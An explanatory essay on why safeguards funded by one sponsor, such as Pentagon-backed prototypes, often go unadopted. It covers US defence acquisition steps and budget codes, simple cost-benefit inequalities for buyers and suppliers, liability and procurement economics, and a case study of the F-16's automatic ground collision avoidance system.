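# Why safety features built for one customer go unadopted

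## The path from a funded prototype to a deployed safeguard

A safeguard is a feature of a product, or a tool used on it, meant to prevent harm. Examples include anti-lock brakes on a truck, software that pulls a fighter jet up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, and a filter that stops an AI model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Governments and other large customers pay for some of the research behind safeguards, usually because they face a hazard themselves. The sponsor is whoever pays for the research or the prototype. The buyer is the office or firm that chooses and pays for the product that will be used. The supplier is the firm that builds the product and could add the safeguard to it.

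A sponsor can fund a safeguard, see it work in trials, and then see the product ship for years without it. Two different failures produce that result, and people often confuse them. Sometimes the sponsor's own organisation does not buy what it funded, for example when a ministry's research office pays for the prototype but its purchasing office leaves it out of the order. In other cases the sponsor buys the safeguard and it works on the sponsor's products, but the supplier's other customers go without it. The two failures need different fixes. The first is a problem of budgets and authority within the sponsor's organisation. In the second, the other customers never had a stake in the prototype, and they will weigh what the safeguard costs them against what it saves. In each case, it is also necessary to rule out the possibility that the safeguard was rightly left out because it was not ready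 or not much use.

Adoption here means use in deployed products, whether by the sponsor or by other customers. Successful trials and signed production contracts do not count as adoption.

### Who decides at each step

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) publishes enough about its purchasing for an outsider to follow a prototype step by step. It is also the federal government's largest sponsor of research, accounting for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

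| Step | What it settles | Who decides in US defence |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Whether the idea works at all | A research agency or a service laboratory |
| Prototype | Whether a working version does the job in a trial | The research office, often with a military service sharing the cost |
| Requirement | What the purchased system must do | The service that will use it, with a joint council for needs that several services share |
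| Budget line | How much money, and in which year | The service proposes, the Secretary's office reviews, Congress appropriates |
| Qualification | Whether the thing is fit for approved use | The programme office plans and pays; test and certification authorities approve |
| Production | How many, and from whom | The official with authority over the programme's milestones |
| Retrofit | Whether products already in use get it | The service that owns the fleet |

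A research office controls the first two steps but has little control over the later ones. A safeguard can drop out at the third step, when the requirement is written, without anyone rejecting it. A requirement is a written statement of what a purchased system must do, and designers, testers and inspectors all work to it. If it sets range, payload and price but omits the safeguard, a supplier who adds one anyway takes on extra cost and weight that nobody has promised to pay for.

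The Pentagon is now rebuilding this step. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered an end to the department's joint system for writing weapon requirements, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal spending. Congress then changed the joint requirements council and created a new kind of official, the portfolio acquisition executive, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets these executives move money and "quickly adjust system features to deliver on time and under budget." One official could therefore add a safeguard without a long round of approvals, or drop one to meet a delivery date. It is too early to know which will happen more often. Congressional appropriators have told GAO's head to compare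 at least three requirements from the old process with three from the new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*.

A program of record is a project with an approved requirement and its own budget line. That status brings funding every year and a staff whose job is to get the project into the field. Few safeguards are big enough to be programs of record themselves. Most have to be included as a feature of another program, such as a truck or a jet, whose manager is responsible for that program's cost and schedule.

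Qualification is the engineering, testing and certification that turn a working prototype into something approved for use. Engineers must show that the device survives heat and vibration, that it does not interfere with nearby equipment, and that mechanics can maintain it. They must repeat much of this work for each type of vehicle or aircraft, so a safeguard that works safely on one model may still be years from approval on another. The next step is retrofit, which means adding the safeguard to products already in use. Military vehicles and aircraft serve for decades, so if only new ones get the safeguard, most of the fleet will lack it for a long time.

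### Research money, procurement money and the gap between them

Congress appropriates money for a stated purpose, and officials may not spend it on another. The research portion of the defence budget was $143.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, which the department divides into numbered codes by type of work. Codes 6.1 to 6.3 run from basic research to advanced technology development and made up $18.9 billion, or 13 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Code 6.4 funds component development and prototypes, and 6.5 funds the development of whole systems. The largest share, $51.8 billion, went to code 6.7, which funds upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production. This code would normally fund the engineering for a retrofit.

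Buying the finished product in quantity requires procurement money, which is a separate appropriation. Programmes usually receive this money after a formal decision to begin production, which the Pentagon calls Milestone C, but some receive it earlier, as Neenan notes in *Defense Primer*, a companion paper on procurement.

*RDTE Budget Activities*, a set of Army budget definitions for fiscal year 2020, states that advanced technology projects "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases." Projects should aim to enter the acquisition process within the department's multi-year spending plan, and successful ones should be available for transition, the defence term for moving a technology from research into a system that someone buys and fields. A research office can therefore meet the definition even if nobody adopts its technology.

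The "valley of death" is the period between the last research payment and the first procurement payment. The sponsor has finished its demonstration and the buyer has no budget line yet, but somebody has to pay for qualification and keep the engineering team together. A project takes almost two years to get from a budget proposal to actual funds, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). There is also a technical gap, because the Army's advanced technology projects generally stand at levels 4 to 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale, while GAO's auditors count most technologies as mature only at level 7. A prototype can therefore be a success by the research office's standard and still be unfinished by the buyer's.

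To bridge the funding gap, one Pentagon programme gives procurement money to projects that have completed development and are waiting for funding through the budget process. It has helped small companies deliver more mine-detection sensors for uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. Only small businesses, or newer entrants with $500 million or less in defence contracts, can apply, which excludes the large contractors that build fighter jets.

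The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering cannot make the services buy a technology. The Under Secretary's office supervises the department's technology work and advises the joint requirements council, but it cannot compel the council to act on that advice, and it cannot certify the services' budgets. Its officials told GAO that they see only headline budget figures, usually with less than two weeks to review them, and must then rely on persuasion. They described several cases in which an operational command asked for a technology that was ready but no service had budgeted for it. These accounts come from the office that would gain from a change, and GAO did not count the cases. Still, GAO asked Congress to consider letting the office certify the services' research budgets, so that it could declare a budget inadequate and force an explanation to Congress. The Army, Navy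 and Air Force all objected, citing delay, lost autonomy and extra work.

The services have complaints too. Under a joint experimentation programme that began in 2021, the research office chose projects and gave the services money to run them. Navy officials said the choices did not always match Navy priorities. Army officials thought the funds were additional, "free money", until the research office made clear in fiscal year 2024 that it would offset them with cuts elsewhere in the Army's research budget. In 2025 the department proposed cancelling the programme. If a service welcomes a prototype that costs it nothing, that is weak evidence that it would give up anything to buy the product.

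### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon now does much of its prototype work under a type of contract called an "other transaction agreement". Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a large body of standard terms on matters such as cost accounting and intellectual property. Prototype agreements do not have to follow it, so the two sides negotiate terms from scratch, which suits firms that would otherwise refuse government work. If the award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production with the same firm without a new competition, under either another such agreement or a standard contract.

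The Department of Defense committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 and $2 billion to production agreements, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The ratio between these figures is not a conversion rate, because production comes years after the prototype and much of it happens under standard contracts, which the department does not systematically trace back to prototypes. When the department tried to list these contracts by hand for fiscal year 2023, it reported 48, but GAO found that only seven of those were standard production contracts. Officials attributed some of the errors to a field missing from the form, which they restored for the following year. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Prototype Other Transactions and the Use of Follow-On Production* (2025) opened in September 2025 to determine whether the department has effective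 processes for moving prototypes into production.

GAO also followed 18 weapon systems that had begun under prototype agreements. Officials had moved or planned to move ten of them to standard contracts for more development before production, and at least two of those ten had reached production by March 2025. Officials hoped to take two others directly from prototype to production, and planned to keep two satellite efforts on prototype agreements throughout. The other four had no settled path. One was a long-range howitzer that the Army cancelled because the gun could not withstand repeated firing. GAO drew the 18 from three groups of weapons and warns that they do not represent the rest.

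### How often prototypes transition

Transition rates are available for three joint prototyping programmes that the research office runs, and they are high. In fiscal year 2023, 42 of 50 projects (84 per cent) transitioned. In 2024, 11 of 14 did (79 per cent), with one of the three programmes yet to report.

I would be wrong to stop there, a critic of the figures might say, and the details bear the critic out.

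The research office counts a prototype as transitioned when it passes to a service's program of record, though it is then still some way from use in the field. In the largest of the three programmes, the services typically provide at least half the money, so a project has a likely buyer from the start. Another programme addresses urgent needs that the Joint Staff or an operational command has already identified. A safeguard that a research agency funds alone, for a hazard that no service has ranked as urgent, starts with much worse prospects of adoption.

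A prototype can reach production, and be counted as a success for doing so, but still go unused. The Army's augmented-reality headset, which Microsoft adapted from a commercial product, went from a prototype to a production agreement and then to nearly 10,000 finished units. The headsets didn't meet soldiers' needs, and GAO reported in June 2026 that they would go into storage, though some might be used in tests.

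A safeguard may also go unadopted because its technology isn't ready. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for programmes that should produce a fieldable prototype, or complete fielding, within five years. Of 40 costly programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology, some of it at readiness level 3 or 4, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Of eight such programmes still on the route, seven still have immature technology. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s. But the 18 programmes are a good reason to check whether a stalled safeguard was finished.

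All of these figures cover technology in general, such as missiles, satellites, software and headsets. None separates out safeguards, so they can't be used to estimate how often a funded safeguard reaches use. A safeguard might be more likely to reach use than a new missile because it is smaller and cheaper, or less likely because it adds nothing to range or firepower.

### Two ways to bind a supplier

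Everything so far depends on a buyer asking for the safeguard. A mandate, by contrast, is a binding rule that every product of a kind must have it, whoever the buyer is. In the United States, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes vehicle safety standards. By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms, which usually means a test that a vehicle passes or fails. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. The agency buys some vehicles on the open market and tests them, and a maker whose vehicles fail faces a recall at its own expense and possible fines. Because the rule binds every maker, no firm loses sales to a rival that left the safeguard out. The standards mostly apply to new vehicles, so cars already on the road generally don't have to be changed.

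A procurement clause that requires a safeguard binds a supplier only in its sales to a particular buyer, so the supplier can still sell the same product to everyone else without the safeguard. If the product lacks what the clause requires, the buyer can refuse delivery, withhold payment or end the contract, and a supplier that knowingly bills the US government on a false claim of compliance risks a fraud suit. Many federal clauses also oblige the supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Few standard clauses apply automatically to a prototype agreement, however, so a safeguard term appears only if officials negotiate it. The clause may require only that the safeguard be present, or it may also require assurance, meaning evidence that the safeguard works as claimed.

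## When a safeguard pays for the buyer and for the supplier

A buyer that isn't required to have a safeguard will ask for one if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. The supplier will then include the safeguard in the products it sells to everyone else if making one common version costs less than making two. Each decision depends on a single inequality. The numbers below are made up for illustration and don't describe any real truck or device.

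### The buyer's decision

An office is about to buy a fleet of trucks and could order a safety device for every one of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of trucks in the purchase | 1,000 |
| Q | One-off cost of qualification | $30 million |
| c | Cost of the device per truck over its lifetime, including upkeep | $20,000 |
| h | Probability that a truck has an accident of the relevant kind in a given year | 0.002 |
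| T | Years of service | 20 |
| e | Share of those accidents that the device prevents | 0.5 |
| L | Loss per accident to everyone it harms, with deaths and injuries valued in money | $5 million |
| s | Share of that loss that falls on the budget of the office making the decision | 0.3 |

The office gains if

N × s × h × T × e × L > Q + N × c

The left side is the loss the office itself avoids, and the right side is what it pays. Each truck is expected to have 0.04 accidents over 20 years. The device prevents half of them, and at $5 million per accident, that avoids $100,000 in losses per truck, or $100 million for the fleet. Qualification costs $30 million and the devices another $20 million. Counting everyone's losses, the purchase is worth $100 million and costs $50 million.

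The office refuses anyway. It bears 30 per cent of the losses, so it would save $30 million by spending $50 million. It has not misjudged the risk or the device. The other $70 million of benefit goes to others whose money the office does not manage, such as the injured, their families and whichever agency pays for medical care.

Rearranging the inequality gives the share above which the office would buy:

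s > (Q/N + c) ÷ (h × T × e × L)

For 1,000 trucks the threshold is 0.5. For 5,000 it drops to 0.26, because each truck bears $6,000 of the qualification cost instead of $30,000. It never drops below 0.2, since the device alone costs a fifth of the loss it prevents. An office with a 30 per cent share would have to buy more than 3,000 trucks for the safeguard to pay.

The sponsor's spending on the prototype, whether $5 million or $500 million, does not affect the office's decision, because that money is gone even if the office doesn't buy. A prototype can help only by improving the office's estimate of e or by lowering Q or c. In the example, Q would have to fall from $30 million to less than $10 million before the office would buy. Cutting the price of the device would not be enough, because the office would only break even if the supplier gave it away.

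Refusing to buy the device is sometimes correct. If trials show that it prevents 20 per cent of accidents instead of 50, the prevented loss falls to $40 million, which is less than the cost, and no reallocation of losses will make the purchase worthwhile. The same happens if the trucks have only eight years left, so a device that would pay on new trucks may not be worth retrofitting to old ones. The example also treats a dollar saved in year 20 as equal to a dollar spent today. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, the $100,000 of prevented losses per truck is worth about $53,000 today, and the purchase barely pays even for all parties combined.

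### The supplier's decision

Suppose the office does buy, and the supplier now has a truck with the device and a truck without it. Let n be the number of trucks it sells to other customers, and V the cost of keeping a separate version for them over the same production run. Let w be the extra amount those customers would pay for the device. The symbol c now stands for the supplier's own cost of adding the device to one truck. The supplier puts it in every truck if

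V > n × (c − w)

Suppose V = $4 million, n = 10,000 and w = $50. If the device costs $500 to add, the supplier loses $450 on each truck it sells to other buyers. The total loss is $4.5 million, which is more than V, so the supplier keeps two versions. If the device costs $400, the loss falls to $3.5 million and the supplier merges them. Engineers who cut the installation cost by $100 would therefore bring the device to 10,000 trucks whose buyers never asked for it.

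The more a supplier sells to other customers, the less likely it is to merge the sponsor's version into its common product. With a device that costs $500 and only 8,000 sales to other customers, the loss would be $3.6 million and the supplier would merge. A sponsor that accounts for most of a supplier's sales has a good chance of changing the common product, while one that accounts for a few per cent will probably get a special edition.

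*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a fuller version of this comparison for companies that sell AI both inside the European Union, under strict rules, and outside it. These companies have already paid the fixed cost of complying in Europe and must decide whether selling the compliant product everywhere is more profitable than maintaining two versions.

V depends largely on how early in production the two versions have to diverge. If a rule affects a model's training data, the company may have to train two models, and V is very large. If a notice on the screen satisfies the rule, V is close to zero. The same applies to carmakers. After a 2018 rule change, Tesla used a software update to cut back its driver-assistance system in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere.

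V is also small for a supplier that already makes different versions for different markets. For example, a defence firm with separate military and civilian product lines can leave the safeguard in the military line at almost no extra cost.

Software is cheap to copy, so c for a software safeguard can be close to zero. But some safeguards need people, and the cost of those people grows with the number of customers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly used 15,000 to 35,000 moderators in 2021.

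The report appeared before the EU had settled its AI law, and its forecasts for AI are inferences from these costs. It has some evidence from privacy law, where companies faced a similar choice after 2018. According to a 2019 thesis it cites, 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere, though only European law required them.

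### When the loss falls on someone else

The 70 per cent of losses that the truck office ignores is what economists call an external cost, harm from a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Liability is the classic way to shift that cost back to the decision-maker, but Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* why it often shifts only part of it.

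In his model, a firm can spend money on care to lower the chance of an accident, and it does so until the last dollar saves it a dollar in expected damages. Those damages are reduced because victims may not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source or it is spread thinly over many people, and because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. In the truck example, if victims sue half the time and the firm has $3 million to meet a $5 million loss, it expects to pay $1.5 million per accident, so s is 0.3.

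Laws that make it easier to sue, or that require firms to hold enough money to pay damages, would raise s. Insurance can raise or lower it. If an insurer charges less for trucks with the device, the buyer gets a yearly saving in place of a rare future loss. If the premium is the same with or without the device, the insurer bears the loss and the buyer has even less reason to want the device.

A government can raise s without a lawsuit by giving the decision to someone responsible for more of the loss. For example, an official who oversees both the vehicle and medical budgets would count savings that the vehicle office leaves out.

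A mandate works without changing s, because the buyer has no choice. Shavell cautions that a regulator cannot see each party's circumstances and so must set one standard for all, suited to the average risk. A fleet that spends most of its time in the depot and has a quarter of the usual accident rate would have to spend the same $50 million to prevent $25 million of harm.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, found that it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. The regulatory standard is set somewhat lower than it would be under regulation alone, and liability pushes the riskier parties to take more care than it requires. Where victims rarely sue or firms have little to lose, liability adds nothing to regulation. Shavell also weighed the administrative cost of each system.

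A mandate or a common standard also changes N. If five offices each buy 1,000 trucks and require their own tests, each has a threshold of 0.5, but the threshold falls to 0.26 for all of them if they accept the same tests and share the cost. They save this much only if one qualification covers every model. A supplier whose whole market is under a mandate no longer has to compare making one version with making two, because it can't sell the version without the device.

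### When customers cannot judge the safeguard

The supplier's other customers might offer only $50 for a device worth far more to them. One reason is that they cannot tell a good device from a bad one. In *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car), Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to show how this can destroy a market.

In his example, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times its quality to the buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, and buyers refuse. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with a quality above 0.75 withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than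 it costs. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

Few markets collapse so completely, but safeguards are unusually hard to judge. In the truck example, someone with one truck and no device would have an accident once every 500 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 would have about two accidents a year without the device and one with it, and a single year's count could easily mislead. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some AI systems are "credence goods", whose quality the customer cannot assess even after using them. A supplier of a good safeguard then has trouble charging more than the supplier of a useless one.

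Published tests help by changing what buyers believe about e. An office that bears 60 per cent of the losses on 1,000 trucks and believes the device prevents 40 per cent of accidents expects to save $48 million, and refuses to buy it. If a credible test puts the figure at 50 per cent, the expected saving rises to $60 million and the office buys. Tests also raise w for the supplier's other customers, if those customers bear enough of the loss to want protection.

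A recognised mark can also make a product more attractive to buyers. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark, which indicates compliance with European product rules, as a sign of quality, though buyers elsewhere may refuse to pay extra for it.

Hidden quality alone does not justify a mandate. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that the lemons problem is general in markets where consumers know less about quality than sellers do, but that a minimum standard may or may not make society better off. Requiring every truck to carry a device is worthwhile only if the device passes the buyer's test with s set to 1.

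### Public purchases as a source of demand

Governments can also act through their own spending. *Public Procurement as an Innovation Policy* (Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo, 2023) distinguishes supply-side policies from demand-side policies. Supply-side policies, such as a grant for a prototype, make research cheaper. Demand-side policies, such as a promise to buy the finished product, make success more profitable by creating a market for the result.

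Companies spend more on research when they expect it to lead to a sale. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched $5.9 trillion of US government contracts to listed firms and found that an extra $10 million in research contracts led firms to spend another $4.7 million of their own money on research. They argue that this is because winning the research contract often meant winning the later order without competition. The average contractor in their data received $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in the purchases that followed.

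No contract contains such a promise, so Belenzon and Cioaca inferred it from where the effect appeared. They found the effect in scientific research that firms would struggle to profit from privately, but not in patents. It also weakened over the decades as the government separated research awards from purchasing. A supplier that builds a safeguard under a research contract without expecting an order therefore has little reason to spend its own money finishing it.

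A buyer's detailed request for research is weak evidence that it will buy the result. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side in its programme for small firms. Conventional competitions named a specific need, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, while open ones let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force could use. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, though such a contract does not in itself mean the technology was adopted. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on the chance of a later contract outside the programme, but made further awards within it more likely.

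The Navy's version of the programme is a close parallel to the truck office. *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2021) used contract data to estimate how much value the contests created and who received it. According to Bhattacharya's summary for Microeconomic Insights, firms received about half. Raising their share to 61 per cent would increase the total value by about 11 per cent, and admitting more firms to the later rounds would increase it by 25 per cent. The Pentagon, however, would gain most for itself if firms received 34 per cent and there were about half as much competition. These are model simulations of one programme over one period, but they show that a public buyer's interest can diverge from the general interest even when nobody is careless.

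One response is to put research and purchase in the same contract. A supplier that develops something only one customer wants risks having that customer force the price down once the development money has been spent, and a follow-on order protects it. But the buyer may commit itself to something that turns out to be of little use. The survey by Chiappinelli and colleagues reports that a combined contract works best when private demand is weak, when the buyer can measure the product's value and when it has strong incentives to drop poor projects. Many safeguards meet the first condition, but their value is hard to measure when the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare.

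Donors committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines followed and more than 150 million children received them. Some of that might have happened anyway, but the commitment tied payment to use, which a prototype contract does not do.

The best evidence that one buyer's purchases can change what other customers do comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2012) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet the LEED environmental standard. Private developers in those cities became more likely to adopt the standard too, and local suppliers invested in the expertise to meet it. In the supplier's inequality, that expertise lowers c. The comparison makes safeguards look somewhat more likely to spread than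 they are, because a green building can save its owner money on energy and attract tenants, so w was probably well above zero from the start.

Across the wider literature, the effects of public procurement on innovation are positive but often modest. After Germany allowed agencies to choose bids partly for their innovation, the firms that won such contracts became slightly more innovative, mainly through incremental improvements. Safeguards could still benefit, since adding a proven device to an existing truck is an incremental improvement. Economics Observatory's *Is public procurement the missing lever for UK industrial strategy* is more favourable, finding effects often stronger than those of comparable supply-side policies, especially when governments combine the two. What Works Growth's *Public procurement Rapid evidence review* urges caution about findings that rest on a handful of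 studies.

### What the inequalities leave out

Both inequalities assume that someone adds up the costs and acts on the total, but many offices reorder what they ordered last time. An official who changes a specification has to do the work and answer for any delay, while one who leaves it alone is unlikely to be blamed for an accident that an optional device might have prevented.

Users may distrust the device. If it brakes when there is nothing in the road, drivers will find a way to disconnect it, and e will be far lower in service than in the trial. Drivers may also reject a device that works well because an earlier one did not, and a published test may not change their minds.

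The hardest omission to correct is conflict with the mission. Some safeguards add weight or slow a vehicle down, and an analyst can include that in c with some effort. Others prevent the product from doing something the buyer wants it to do. A commander who believes a safeguard could lose a battle will not put a dollar figure on that risk, and a lower price or a larger share of the accident losses is unlikely to change the commander's mind.

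## Who pays after the research ends: collision avoidance in fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes the controls from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots feared that it would interfere in combat, since pulling up too early could spoil an attack. The US Air Force's research laboratory began work on it in 1984, but the Air Force did not start putting it on operational F-16s until September 2014. The sponsor and the buyer were both parts of the Air Force, which owned the aircraft and employed the pilots that the software would save.

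The accidents the system prevents usually involve aircraft that are working properly. A pilot loses track of which way is up, concentrates too hard on a target, or passes out in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Safety investigators call these crashes controlled flight into terrain. They cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's article for the laboratory, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

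### How it works

The Air Force had already tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the laboratory's collision avoidance programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alarm, and pilots ignored or switched off alarms that sounded too early. In June 2009 Captain George Houghton flew into the ground while practising strafing attacks at night. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that he had not responded to three cockpit alert systems or to a ground controller telling him to pull up.

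Auto GCAS does not depend on the pilot's response. It works in five steps:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the height of the terrain.
2. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map. The computer scans the ground ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. The computer continuously predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began.
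4. As that path nears the terrain profile, arrow-shaped marks converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
5. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Earlier systems used altitude as the trigger, and a simplified calculation shows why that worked badly. An aircraft that pulls up at n g while flying at v metres per second follows roughly a circle, with a radius in metres of

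r = v² ÷ ((n − 1) × 9.8)

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle γ loses a height of r × (1 − cos γ) before it levels out, where r is the radius of the pull-out. At 250 metres per second and 5 g, the radius is about 1,600 metres. The aircraft therefore needs 24 metres to recover from a 10-degree dive and 800 metres to recover from a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost while it rolls upright. An alarm set at 800 metres would sound constantly in low-level flight, while one set at 24 metres would sound too late in a steep attack.

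The remaining problem was how long the software should wait before acting. Test pilots flew at the ground from many dive and bank angles, and Burns's team found that they did not like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from it. The team therefore set the software to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the software rarely interrupts a manoeuvre the pilot has under control. This removed most of the conflict between protecting pilots and leaving them free to attack. Pilots can also set a minimum height for each mission, and the system stays inactive above it.

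Pilots also wanted the final say over the aircraft, and the test team at first let them override the recovery at any time. The team changed its mind after tests showed that a push in the wrong direction lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to a catalogue of aviation hazards kept by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The computer now locks out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, though the pilot can pull up harder or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. A disoriented pilot can also start the recovery by hand.

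### Thirty years from the laboratory to the fleet

Engineers first tried collision avoidance in the mid-1980s on a modified F-16. In 1998 the Air Force and NASA demonstrated a version built by Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer. Sweden also took part in flight tests during that period. Mark Wilkins, a retired Air Force colonel, told FlightGlobal in 2009 that the software still had some bugs but the flights proved the idea was feasible.

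Years passed before anyone tried to turn the technology into a product. NLR dates the new effort to 2004. *Symposium presents case study in saving lives* (Mayer, 2010), an Air Force news article, credits it to interest from the Defense Safety Oversight Council in 2005. Air & Space Forces Magazine says serious work on an operational system began in early 2007. These dates probably mark successive stages of one restart.

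Research money could pay for the tests but not for equipping the fleet. In 2009 Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons, told FlightGlobal that the project had been shelved. Two months later FlightGlobal reported that the command had made a mistake. The Air Force had approved funding to install the system on newer F-16s (Block 40 and above) and had included it in its plans for the F-22 and F-35. The mistake suggests that the project did not have a high profile at the command, even though its squadrons would be using the system.

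After 103 test flights, the laboratory handed the work in 2010 to the offices that manage the three fighters. The tests included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012). More flights began in autumn 2011 to fit the software to the operational F-16. The Air Force expected to equip about 640 aircraft by spring 2014 but did not begin until September 2014.

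Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions during the next three months. The system saved its first pilot in November 2014, the same month as the first death, and another less than two months later. The second pilot it saved had known both dead men and wrote to the laboratory that earlier installation might have prevented both accidents.

### How much of the delay was technical

NLR attributes the long wait to data storage, which was not good enough in the mid-1980s to put the working system on operational aircraft. This is plausible, because the software needs a terrain map of everywhere the aircraft might fly. Another obstacle was that the F-16s then in service had analogue flight control computers, which had no software to modify.

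These problems could account for the 14 years from 1984 to 1998, nearly half of the total. They may account for less, since storage improved throughout and a committed buyer might have paid for a solution sooner. They do not explain the later delay well. After the 1998 demonstration, the Air Force took another six to nine years, depending on which restart date one uses, to begin a serious effort to field the system, and for most of that time the safeguard had no buyer. The bugs and the pilots' distrust were reasons to continue the work, and the later programme dealt with both.

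Most of the last seven years, from 2007 to 2014, were spent on development and qualification. Some of that time may have been due to delays, since FlightGlobal reported in 2009 that the software would reach the F-16 after 2012. Even with a willing buyer in 1998, the Air Force would probably have needed several years to get the system into service.

The Air Force lost an average of 2.6 F-16s and 1.8 lives a year in ground collisions between 1992 and 2004. At that rate, a nine-year gap would mean roughly 24 aircraft and 17 lives lost. The number of preventable losses is lower, because these averages include older F-16s that could not have run the software.

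### The price of a lost aircraft

The Air Force as a whole would bear nearly all the losses from these accidents, so by the buyer's condition in the previous section it should have been quite willing to buy collision avoidance. But the office that pays for an F-16 upgrade does not get its money back when the upgrade prevents a crash.

The Defense Science Board (1997), a panel of outside advisers, had already warned the Pentagon about this in February 1997. It reported that military aviation accidents cost about a billion dollars a year, and that the department rarely included this in an aircraft's lifetime cost. In April 1996 the Secretary of Defense had ordered the services to install certain safety equipment, and all of them appeared to be having trouble finding the money. The board proposed a separate budget to cover aviation safety equipment from design to deployment, with $50 million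 in fiscal year 1997, $100 million in 1998 and $200 million a year after that. *Military Aviation Safety*, a later Congressional Research Service report, still listed "fencing off" money for safety as an option for the Pentagon.

The Defense Safety Oversight Council, where Wilkins worked as an analyst, was a Pentagon body charged with reducing accidents across the services. It was the first office with influence over several services to have this as its main job. The Secretary of Defense had ordered a 75 per cent cut in accidents, and ground and mid-air collisions were the two leading causes of aviation losses. The council's interest brought together the laboratory, Air Combat Command, NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force command that developed and bought equipment.

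*Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS*, a 2013 FlightGlobal article, reports that the Pentagon came to favour the system because it could save money on lost aircraft. NLR's catalogue gives the same explanation but draws on that article, so it is not independent confirmation.

An Air Force engineer told Fabara that the system would save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the rest of the F-16's service life. The financial savings come to about $830,000 for each of the 640 aircraft due to receive the software, so the purchase would pay for itself if qualification and installation cost less than that per aircraft. On the newer F-16s the system was purely a software update, so each additional copy cost little and most of the expense was in development and testing.

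Savings alone cannot explain the timing, though, because crashed fighters were also expensive in 1998, when the Air Force had more F-16s to protect. The order to cut accidents came later and gave a particular group of officials a reason to take up the cost argument. FlightGlobal also noted in 2009 that the Air Force expected its fighter fleet to shrink, which would make each loss matter more. It isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed, but the order probably did the most to restart the work, and the savings then helped win the funding.

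Even then, the laboratory had to sell the system within its own organisation. General Donald Hoffman, who led the command responsible for both the laboratory and the purchasing centre, said in 2010 that the case was mainly about how to get "perhaps an unwilling customer" to accept a technology that paid for itself. Joe Sciabica, the laboratory's executive director, said its work does not end with a successful demonstration. A panel that included Sciabica, the general in charge of fighter purchases and a Lockheed Martin representative credited the team's persistence in proving the system was mature. All three organisations had an interest in giving that account, but the years the system went without a buyer support it.

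### Losses and rescues

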